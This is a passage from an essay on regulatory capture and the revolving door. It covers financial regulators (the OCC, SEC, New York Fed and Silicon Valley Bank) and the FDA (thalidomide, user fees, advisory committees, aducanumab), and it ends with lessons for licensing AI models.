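Federal agencies gave the financial industry much of what it wanted in the two decades before the crisis. One of Kwak's examples is the case of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees. While the case was under way, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. That made the fees subject only to the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business for the state's favorable rules. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency, and Citibank won.

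In 2003 the OCC proposed to override more state laws. It received over 2,700 comment letters, and most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan. The agency kept the plan's central provisions anyway. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. In return, the SEC gained new powers to oversee them, which it hardly used.

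Kwak traces this pattern partly to cultural capture through identity, status and relationships. Because of the revolving door, bankers and their supervisors were "really the same people" at different stages of their careers, so supervisors could easily identify with the banks. From 2009 to the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial agencies registered as lobbyists. When staff from the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large bank in 2010, an executive mistook an employee of the agency that supervised the bank for one of them, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

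Bankers also had status from their pay and the academic prestige of their ideas. At one point financial firms hired 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics of value at risk had to choose between new models that famous economists supported and old rules known to be crude. The old rules treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, so preferring the new models was not foolish.

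Relationships can influence regulators simply because people find it harder to act against someone they see regularly. A blogger who attended a friendly meeting with Treasury officials in 2009 wrote that he had come away "corrupted, a little," though he received nothing of value except cookies. Banks can keep up such contact for years, while consumer groups usually cannot. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, then chair of the agency that regulates derivatives, said that large institutions or corporations probably accounted for more than 90% of his agency's 475 meetings over five months.

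All of this could have happened because regulators honestly agreed with the banks. A policy can be reasonable and still turn out badly, and many economists sincerely believed that freer markets would make credit cheaper. Presidents from Ronald Reagan onward also appointed officials who already favored deregulation. Kwak accepts these explanations and claims only that cultural capture "is likely to have lent a helping hand."

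An agency's failure to enforce its own rules is the easiest conduct to condemn. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings institutions, let the lender IndyMac backdate an injection of capital so that IndyMac looked sounder than it was. A financial motive is enough to explain this, because the office was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and Kwak describes it as trying to attract them with the promise of lax regulation. Cultural capture may not be the explanation, and belief in free markets is not, since markets depend on accurate accounts.

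Kwak's remedies include recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds and appointing official devil's advocates to argue against an agency's preferred view. But a critic needs some power to be useful. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalization was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary attacked the argument, and policy did not change.

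### The Beim report

After the crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest banks, asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out what had gone wrong. In his 2009 report, Beim described a culture "too risk-averse to respond quickly and flexibly to new challenges." He wrote that a number of people believed supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and, as a result, had been less aggressive in finding problems and following up on them.

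A supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," and Beim put the remark in a footnote. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), he said senior officers asked him to remove it but gave no argument for doing so, and he refused.

The report is better evidence than a theory about human nature because it came from people who had watched the work. But they were describing one institution after a disaster, when it was clear which warnings had mattered. Their accounts also mix deference to banks with fear of contradicting a boss. An examiner who keeps quiet out of fear may understand the bank's risks well and have no sympathy for its managers.

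Beim recommended hiring outspoken examiners, and the New York Fed's experience with Carmen Segarra shows how hard that can be. In 2011 it hired Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says that superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months, citing her performance. Segarra had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, and the recordings became public in September 2014. That November, Beim and William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, testified before a Senate panel (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-570*, 2014). A judge had dismissed Segarra's lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding who was right about Goldman.

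### Why a future job could make an official tougher

People usually worry that the revolving door leads officials to go easy on companies they hope to join. Barney Frank, a former congressman who helped write the post-crisis reforms, said that expecting anyone to criticize a prospective employer "goes against what we know about human nature." He was speaking about credit rating agencies, private firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. But the prospect of a future job can also discourage leniency, as the economist Elisabeth Kempf explains in *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019).

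The prospect of a bank job can encourage skilled enforcement or leniency, depending on why the bank hires officials. If it wants someone who understands the rules, an official can earn a higher salary by learning them thoroughly and enforcing them with skill. Economists call this the human-capital explanation. Under the quid-pro-quo explanation, the bank wants influence or is paying for past favors, so leniency raises her salary.

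Regulators' efforts to gain marketable skills can also do harm. Officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules benefit when the rules are complicated, so they may favor complexity that helps nobody else. Lucca and colleagues call this "regulatory schooling." Evidence that regulators were not lenient would not rule out this harm.

### Lawyers, bank regulators and the firms that hire them

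deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms. The researchers could not judge them by wins and losses, since 93% of cases ended in settlement. They looked instead at the damages the SEC collected, whether it charged the chief executive, and whether the case also led to criminal proceedings.

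SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defend clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for number of such cases defended, rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

Lawyers who left for other firms mostly did not look tougher, which is evidence against the explanation that abler lawyers both win more and get better offers. Lawyers based in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff showed some signs of softness, but each group did so in only some of the outcomes.

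The largest gap in the study is the cases the SEC never brought. A lawyer who wanted to do a favor could recommend dropping an investigation, which would leave no court record. The researchers tried to address this by looking at heavily publicized cases, which would be hard to drop, and found no difference there. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still called the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

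Lucca and colleagues used a professional networking site to collect 34,064 career histories that included a job at a federal or state banking agency. They compared job moves between 1990 and 2013 with the number of severe enforcement orders in each state and year. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should leave for the private sector when enforcement is intense.

More staff left the agencies when enforcement increased, but the effect was small. A typical increase in enforcement (one standard deviation) was associated with about 0.3 extra departures a year for every 100 people in the sample, compared with an average of 3.5. It was also associated with about 1.7 extra arrivals, so the stronger result is that agencies hire more when they are busy.

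These totals don't show whether any individual official did a favor. Banks under severe orders also need people who know how to satisfy examiners, so departures might rise even if some of the people leaving had been lenient. The researchers call the evidence "admittedly naïve." One of the three, David Lucca, worked at the New York Fed, as the paper states on its first page. But a related study by Lucca, Seru, Trebbi and Sumit Agarwal found a similar pattern, with state regulators moving to the private sector more often where they had rated banks more harshly.

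*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) tracked executives at financial firms between 2001 and 2015 who had worked at agencies such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. Investors might have expected better risk management or friendlier treatment from regulators, so the rise alone is weak evidence for either explanation.

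In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator, its share-price swings not explained by the wider market were about 7.5% smaller than average. The firms also borrowed less and paid out less in dividends. None of this happened when firms hired executives without regulatory experience, or from an agency that did not regulate them. The hire may not have caused these changes, because a firm that has already decided to become safer may hire a former regulator as part of the plan. Either way, these firms do not appear to have hired former regulators to get permission to take risks.

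Shive and Forster found little sign of lower fines or less enforcement in the two years before and after a hire. Most supervision is private and they could observe only public actions, so they conclude just that any trading of favors "is not flagrant."

### Analysts and patent examiners

Two other studies did find favors. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. Like the study of judges, it compared changes over the same period, in this case changes in ratings from the departing analyst's agency and from other agencies.

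The departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of other companies they covered, so they were probably not just generous raters in general. The inflated ratings also became less informative, judging by market measures of the companies' credit.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found a similar pattern at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient toward other potential employers. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions. This timing suggests that job prospects influenced the examiners, since admiration for certain firms would not weaken in a recession.

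The extra patents were broader, and later inventors cited them less, a common sign of low quality. In an appendix, Tabakovic and Wollmann estimate that examiners eliminated 1.42 fewer claims from an application when it came from a future employer. Of the revolving-door studies here, this one comes closest to Carpenter and Moss's standard because it shows lower quality as well as a benefit to the firms, though it does not show that the firms arranged the favors.

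### When each motive wins

| Officials | Later employers | What happened before they left |
|---|---|---|
| SEC trial lawyers | Law firms that defend companies against the SEC | Those who joined specialist firms had won larger damages |
| Bank regulators | Private-sector employers | Departures rose slightly when enforcement was intense |
| Credit analysts | Companies they had rated | They inflated those companies' ratings |
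| Patent examiners | Firms whose applications they handled | They granted those firms more patents |

The pattern suggests that it matters who gains from a lenient decision. An analyst's future employer is the company that receives the higher rating. A law firm that hires an SEC lawyer usually wasn't the defendant in that lawyer's cases, and it earns more when the SEC is aggressive and companies need defending. It can also judge lawyers' skill from the court record. In the less public parts of supervision, such as private ratings and unpublished agreements, only the bank is in a position to recognize a favor.

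The influence of future employers also depends on timing. According to ProMarket, Kempf found that analysts at the rating agency Moody's did not, on average, treat their future employers differently, but their ratings of those employers got worse in their last year at the agency. Until analysts have a particular offer in view, a good reputation with every possible employer is worth more to them than a favor to one.

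These are inferences from a few studies of different professions, and no one has tested them together in a single agency. A broader review, summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), also concluded that the revolving door's effects vary by agency.

The revolving door can also distort a market even if no official becomes lenient. Brezis and Cariolle studied the 20 biggest diversified American banks and found that the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most "bureaucratic capital," meaning the knowledge and connections that come with office. Smaller banks then face the same rules with less of that knowledge and fewer of those connections.

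Regulators also hire from industry. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not, but they had data on only 195 lawyer-case pairings. Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research in which regulators favored their former employers, but less so as time passed. If this pattern holds, a new recruit's first assignments would need the most care.

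### Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day. The danger was simple enough to see without a complex model. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover.

In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had issued six findings in late 2021 about how the bank would meet withdrawals, and three more in May 2022 about weak board oversight and poor risk management. They discussed interest rate risk with the bank's executives in October 2022 and issued a formal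 finding in November, four months before the bank failed. Staff also spent more than seven months on an informal enforcement agreement but never completed it.

Supervisors' lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. The review found that they did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and that they had rated its governance satisfactory for years despite repeated signs of weakness. But they had identified most of the faults that led to its failure, and did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

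Barr's review blamed a change in policy as well as slow staff work. A 2018 law relaxed rules for banks of this size, and the Federal Reserve went further than the law required. Supervisors told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked Congress in 2015 for the kind of relief it later granted. The episode fits the view that officials' use of what they know depends on power and politics at least as well as it fits cultural capture. Nothing in the review suggests that examiners were seeking jobs in the industry.

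The review is weakened by the Federal Reserve's role in judging itself and by Barr's preference for stricter rules than those of the officials who had loosened them. Michelle Bowman, a governor with the opposite leaning, criticized the review as hurried and limited, and she replaced Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025. That October the Federal Reserve planned to cut its Washington supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026. A smaller staff could still act faster if its superiors backed it, but fewer people would be available to notice the next bank that grows faster than its supervision.

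### Cooling-off rules

Cooling-off rules make officials wait before taking certain jobs or contacting their old agencies. Congress passed the main one for bank examiners in 2004, after the lead federal examiner at Riggs Bank left to become an executive there and investigators exposed the bank's failure to stop money laundering. For one year, senior examiners may not accept pay from a bank they recently supervised, whether as employees, directors or consultants.

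In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended the rule to more of its examiners and barred former officers of its regional banks from representing companies before its staff for a year. Senior SEC officials face a similar one-year ban on appearing before the agency, but POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that they can still advise their new colleagues behind the scenes. An ethics pledge that President Joe Biden required of political appointees in 2021 limited some of that advice. Donald Trump revoked the pledge in January 2025, but the statutory one-year rules remained.

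Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the crisis, called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. The consumer group Public Citizen also pressed for tighter rules in *Conflicts of Interest and the Revolving Door* (2015). Their case is strongest where favors leave no trace. Bribery requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can reveal. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) note that the revolving door can influence officials without one, because an official need only notice whom companies have hired in the past.

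A ban on later bank jobs would make it harder to recruit regulators. Lucca and colleagues estimate that about 88% of people who entered banking regulation in 1988 stayed for three years or more, compared with 64% of those who entered in 2008. Regulators with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others, and the typical stay was six years. A young specialist who could never work for a bank afterward might not join, or might ask for a banker's salary. A total ban would also remove the incentive that seems to have made SEC lawyers tougher.

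Direct evidence on revolving-door rules is scarce, but *Closing the Revolving Door*, by the economists Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, studies federal restrictions on later employment that apply only to officials whose base salary exceeds a threshold. Salaries bunched just below the threshold, particularly at agencies with broad powers over high-paying industries. Officials were apparently giving up pay to keep their job options open, which means that the restrictions burden officials and that they can avoid them.

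The studies of analysts and examiners suggest that the most useful rule would be a ban on joining a company one has just judged. The favors went to particular future employers, and at Moody's the ratings worsened in the analysts' last year. Such a ban removes the reward for a favor, at least for a while. A ban on calling former colleagues addresses a different problem, the sale of contacts. Clients lose those contacts when a lobbyist's former senator retires.

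The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a further safeguard at rating agencies. An analyst can still leave for a company he or she helped to rate, but the agency must then review the ratings from the analyst's last year and correct any that the conflict of interest influenced. Bank supervisors could do the same with an examiner's last few reports, though the reviewer would need to understand the bank as well as the departing examiner did.

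## Drug regulation at the US Food and Drug Administration

Bank examiners found most of Silicon Valley Bank's faults but did not make it fix them in time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is in a stronger position because a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the agency approves it. Its reviewers need extensive knowledge of medicine and statistics, and the companies whose drugs they review pay for much of their work.

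### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Companies sold the drug in 46 countries, advertised it as completely safe and gave doctors free samples for pregnant women with morning sickness, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before.

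When Kelsey reviewed thalidomide, doctors had not yet linked it to birth defects. But she could see that Merrell's studies of how the body absorbs the drug were thin and that many of its clinical reports were little more than testimonials. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for months. She then asked Merrell for evidence that the drug would not harm a fetus, and the company had none.

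Later accounts give different reasons for Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide. *Safety in treatment* cites the lack of safety data, while *Thalidomide-Revisited* cites the nerve damage. These reasons are compatible, because the nerve damage led Kelsey to consider what else the data might be missing.

Kelsey's knowledge kept thalidomide off the US market only because the law gave her a way to act on it. Under a 1938 statute, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the company applied unless the FDA objected. Kelsey repeatedly declared Merrell's application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Merrell complained to her superiors, but they backed her. The drug's German maker withdrew it in November 1961, and Merrell gave up its application the following March. By then thalidomide had caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 children, nearly all of them outside the United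 States.

The American cases came from the distribution of unapproved drugs for research, which Kelsey did not control. Companies could hand out these drugs with almost no supervision, and Merrell had sent about 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, some of whose patients were pregnant.

In October 1962 Congress closed that gap and gave reviewers more power. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations." They also had to give the FDA their records, report side effects, and get consent from patients in trials. The FDA now had to approve a drug before it could be sold, so a drug could no longer reach the market simply because a deadline had passed.

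These rules reduce how much an official has to know. The state senator in the earlier example had to decide whether to believe a company that called an audit rule infeasible, though she could learn nothing from the claim because the company would say the same of any audit rule. A drug reviewer can set aside a company's assurances and ask for the trial data. Kelsey only had to notice that Merrell had not shown thalidomide was safe, and did not have to prove that it was dangerous.

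The new powers also let outside experts correct old decisions. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to help review drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. By 1984, the agency had judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. University doctors had doubted some of those products for years but could not get them off the market.

### User fees and deadlines

The FDA once approved most new drugs within a few months, but reviews slowed as the agency added requirements after thalidomide, according to the Harvard Gazette. By the 1980s companies and patients, including people with AIDS, were complaining that reviews took too long.

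Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies pay a fee when they apply, now more than $4 million for most applications with new clinical data. In return, the FDA has agreed to a goal of deciding 90% of applications on time, which means within six months for drugs that offer a major advance and ten months for most others. Industry and the agency renegotiate these goals every five years, and the next agreements must reach Congress by January 15, 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*.

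In 2008, company fees paid for about half of the FDA's spending on new drug reviews. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. That figure fits the drug program rather than the whole agency, because fees reached a record of nearly 51% of the FDA's total budget only in fiscal year 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Fees from drug companies paid for expertise that Congress had not been willing to fund. The FDA's drug center had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. A company owes the fee whether or not the agency approves its drug, and it cannot take its application to a more lenient American regulator, as savings institutions once could.

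The FDA depends on the industry less directly. It could lose the money that pays its reviewers if it misses its goals or its fee agreement with the industry lapses. AI Now also objects that the agency reports to companies on how it spends their fees and meets with them far more often than with the public.

Daniel Carpenter, who helped set the standard of proof for capture described earlier, worked with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn to test whether the deadlines affect safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with other drugs, counting how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

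In the first version of the study, the rates were 14% for drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the others. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter admitted that the team had missed four or five warnings, though he said many were also missing from the agency's own records. The corrected rates were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The difference remained, but it is based on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors matter.

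*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that drug approvals clustered around review deadlines. Before 1992, approvals of important new drugs did not bunch up in the sixth month of review. Once the six-month deadline applied, the approval rate in that month was eight times the rate in the fourth month, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Approvals of ordinary drugs peaked at 12 months while that was the deadline, then at ten months after the deadline changed to ten.

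They then compared 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, adjusting for the disease each drug treated, its novelty and the company's experience. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning, equivalent to a rise from 5% to about 15%. Their odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high.

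Drugs with worrying data may take longer to review and so pile up at the deadline. But the comparison group also includes drugs that ran past the deadline, which were presumably the hardest cases. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the rush hurts the last stage of a review, when the agency decides what the label should say and how to manage risks.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject the finding in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say that the 2012 analysis left out obvious alternative explanations and contained clear errors, and that the link is neither robust nor statistically significant once they correct both. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had a clear interest in the result, but he had also been right about mistakes in the first study.

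Evidence from other countries suggests that deadlines cause safety problems even without fees. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times later had more serious side effects, including deaths.

If that is right, replacing the fees with taxpayers' money would not fix the problem unless Congress also loosened the deadlines. The deadline effect is also not good evidence of capture. Patients wanted faster approval too, and Carpenter and colleagues point out that companies may also lose when a drug they hurried to market fails. None of these safety counts include the lives saved by approving good drugs faster.

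### Advisers with ties to companies

The FDA can ask an advisory committee of outside doctors and scientists to vote in public on difficult decisions, but it does not have to follow the vote. Many of the best specialists have worked for drug companies, so banning every financial tie would deprive the committees of their expertise.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, examined 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members with no ties, members with ties only to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) and members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. The last column of the table is an illustration that assumes a member with no ties has an even chance of voting for the sponsor.

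| Member's financial ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor, compared with no ties | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Someone who advises five rival companies has little to gain from pleasing one of them, and may just be an expert in high demand. Counting a member's ties would therefore be a misleading way to measure bias, since a member with one tie may be more biased than a member with five.

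The study cannot show that payments changed anyone's mind. A company is likely to invite doctors who already think well of its drug onto its advisory board, just as lobbyists seek out friendly legislators. The votes also don't establish whether the drugs deserved approval. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a later paper, which concluded that conflicts have little practical effect on the outcome of votes. Both results could hold, because the majority often stays the same even when a few members lean one way.

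Committees also include patient and consumer representatives, whose ties to industry can be less visible. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review, often without anyone at the meeting disclosing the connection. They did not test whether these representatives voted differently, but they note that at least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous.

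Members of the public who testify often have similar ties. PharmaVoice reported that speakers disclosed a conflict of interest in 43% of 1,481 testimonies over nine years. The FDA encourages such disclosure but does not require it. Many of the speakers were patients whose travel a company had paid for. Their testimony can still be truthful, but a company is unlikely to pay for the travel of patients its drug has harmed.

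### Where reviewers go next

In 2016, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, doctors at Oregon Health & Science University, published a study of how many FDA reviewers later work for the drug industry. They looked for 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 in government personnel records, LinkedIn, scientific papers and company websites. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 worked or consulted for drug companies. That is 27% of all the reviewers, which is probably too low because Bien and Prasad could not find out where eight of the 55 worked, according to Mezher (2016) in *FDA and the Public Interest*.

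Bien and Prasad's count measures how often FDA reviewers move to industry, but not whether these moves affected any decision. They could not compare approvals with rejections because the FDA keeps the documents on rejected drugs secret. Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, said in KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* that so many people check each decision that it would be hard for one reviewer to do something improper unnoticed. He added that former reviewers help companies submit complete applications.

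In a doctoral dissertation, *The FDA Revolving Door*, Yang (2023) linked reviewers' careers to their decisions, following 724 reviewers and 1,121 applications from 2009 to 2019. About a fifth of the reviewers later joined drug companies that had applied to the agency. Drugs approved by supervisors who later joined the industry drew more reports of side effects after going on sale. Junior reviewers who later joined the industry spent longer on their reviews than those who did not.

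This resembles the split in the studies of SEC lawyers and patent examiners. A junior reviewer has little power to do favors, so working hard is the best way to impress a future employer, while a supervisor can approve a doubtful drug. The measure of quality is crude, since a drug that more people take will produce more adverse event reports even if it is no more dangerous. Companies that hired experienced reviewers later had safer drugs by the same measure, so the public may have benefited from the moves.

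The rules for former FDA officials have the same gap as those for former SEC officials. BMJ Group's *Practice highlights "critical loophole" in the revolving door* (2024) described an investigation that found that the FDA was telling departing staff they could still influence the agency behind the scenes.

### Aducanumab

All of these channels were present when the FDA considered aducanumab, Biogen's antibody drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two trials with about 3,300 patients in total because an early analysis predicted that both would fail.

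Biogen then looked at data that came in after the cutoff for that analysis. In one trial, patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other, the drug did not help. About a third of patients on the high dose had brain swelling, usually without symptoms.

Biogen took the new analysis to the FDA, which agreed in June 2019 to work with the company on interpreting the data. Billy Dunn, who ran the agency's neuroscience office, led the work for the FDA. The FDA and Biogen later wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, though the FDA normally writes its own. FDA statistician Tristan Massie reviewed the same trials and concluded that they did not show the drug worked.

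The committee met in November 2020. Its main question was whether the positive trial could count as the primary evidence that aducanumab was effective. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway through accelerated approval, which lets the agency rely on a substitute measure, in this case less amyloid, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and Biogen had until 2030 to report the results. At the 2020 meeting, agency officials had told the advisers that they were not using amyloid as a substitute measure, so the committee never voted on whether lower amyloid justified approval. Three committee members resigned after the FDA's decision.

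After an investigation, the staff of two House committees published *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* in December 2022. The report called the drug's approval process "rife with irregularities." It counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in about a year, and said the agency had not properly recorded some of its contacts. It also found that the joint briefing document did not fairly present the disagreement inside the FDA, and that the agency had considered ordinary approval for nine months before switching to the accelerated procedure within about three weeks.

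The FDA replied that it had based its decision on a scientific evaluation of the data, that frequent contact with companies is part of its job, and that its internal review had found the contacts with Biogen appropriate. Later evidence has supported its scientific argument more than critics expected. In large trials, two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, cleared amyloid and modestly slowed decline. These results make it more plausible that removing amyloid helps patients, though the FDA did not have them in 2021.

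The agency had the relevant expertise, since its own statistician and ten of its 11 outside advisers had identified the problem. But Biogen had helped prepare the document that those advisers read, and the officials who weighed the objections had worked with the company for two years. Kwak's account of relationships fits this history well, but so does the simpler explanation that Dunn and his colleagues sincerely believed in the drug and wanted to give desperate patients something. Patient groups were pressing for approval, and one of the largest, the Alzheimer's Association, took money from drug companies, including Biogen.

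The evidence for capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Biogen wanted the approval and worked for it, and the decision went against most independent advice. But nobody has shown that the close contact, rather than the officials' own convictions, produced the decision. The fees are a weak explanation, because the European Medicines Agency depends on company fees even more than the FDA does and rejected the drug in December 2021.

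Other institutions limited the damage. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in April 2022 to cover aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials, and few people took it. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial. It said it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments and that safety and effectiveness were not the reason. Dunn had left the FDA in 2023 and joined the board of Prothena, another company developing Alzheimer's drugs, within three months.

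### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the new FDA commissioner, Martin Makary, limited the role of industry employees on advisory committees. According to Bloomberg Law's *RFK Jr. Taps Drug Chief From Revolving Door He Vowed to Close*, he also said his team was considering ways to stop regulators from leaving for industry, but noted that it is a "free country." A few months later the administration chose George Tidmarsh, a longtime drug executive, to run the drug center. He gave up his industry roles to take the job, which he left that November.

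Industry representatives on these committees serve openly in that role and do not vote. The policy therefore removed the people whose bias was easiest to discount, but did nothing about voting members whose advocacy groups take company money.

The larger change may be that the agency consults its committees less. *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* (Craven, 2026) describes a review by Robin Forrest and colleagues of 15 studies of FDA decisions. The agency usually agreed with its advisers, and when it disagreed it was usually more cautious than they were, which makes aducanumab an exception. Forrest and colleagues suggest that the decline in committee meetings may be a way to limit independent scrutiny. They warn that the evidence is thin, since two-thirds of the studies measured only how fast the agency approved drugs.

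The FDA has also lost staff. The health department announced 3,500 job cuts at the agency in March 2025, and more than half of its top leaders left within about a year, many of them for drug companies, according to BioSpace's *FDA's Lost Leaders*. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the drug center when it approved aducanumab, went to Pfizer. When experienced reviewers leave, those who remain have less time and knowledge to question a company, regardless of their loyalties.

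In June 2025 the FDA created vouchers that cut its target time for reviewing selected drugs to one or two months. If the deadline studies are right, those drugs deserve the closest monitoring after they go on sale.

### Licensing AI models like drugs

Some people want the government to approve powerful AI models before release, as it approves drugs. The AI Now Institute concluded that the FDA gets its power from deciding whether each drug can be sold. An AI company can release a model, or use one internally, without anyone's approval, and it may treat a later fine as a cost of doing business.

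The history of thalidomide supports AI Now on this point. An engineer in a government office who doubts a company's safety tests can write a memo, whereas Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market until Merrell answered her. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two. It would let the secretary of commerce stop a model, but only on evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The government would have to prove the danger, whereas the 1962 drug law put the burden of proof on the company.

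Licensing would work less well for AI if reviewers had no agreed test to require. A drug trial gives some patients the drug and others a placebo, then counts who gets better. Nobody can run such a trial to measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Reviewers would have to rely more on judgment, so the outcome would depend more on who they are. Experts disagreed widely about aducanumab even with data from thousands of patients.

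AI Now expects an AI regulator to face the familiar pressures of lobbying, fees and future jobs, along with two that matter more for AI. One is that agencies often hire consultants, who may have conflicts of interest. The consulting firm McKinsey worked for the FDA and for opioid makers at the same time. The other is that auditing an AI model takes large amounts of computing power, which an agency would probably rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose AI products it would have to judge.

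The FDA's funding offers a partial answer to the risk of capture. A drug company pays for its review, but it cannot choose the reviewer or withhold payment if the reviewer rejects the drug. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large AI developer would hire its own verifier, and even a licensed verifier who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the developer. Congress could remove that incentive by having the agency assign the verifiers, with developers still paying for them.

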